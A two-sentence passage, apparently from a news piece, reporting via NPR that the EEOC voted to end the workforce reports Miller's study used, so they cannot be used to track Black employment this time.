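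Miller's study depended on workforce reports that the EEOC has voted to end, according to NPR. Nobody will therefore be able to use them to track Black employment this time.
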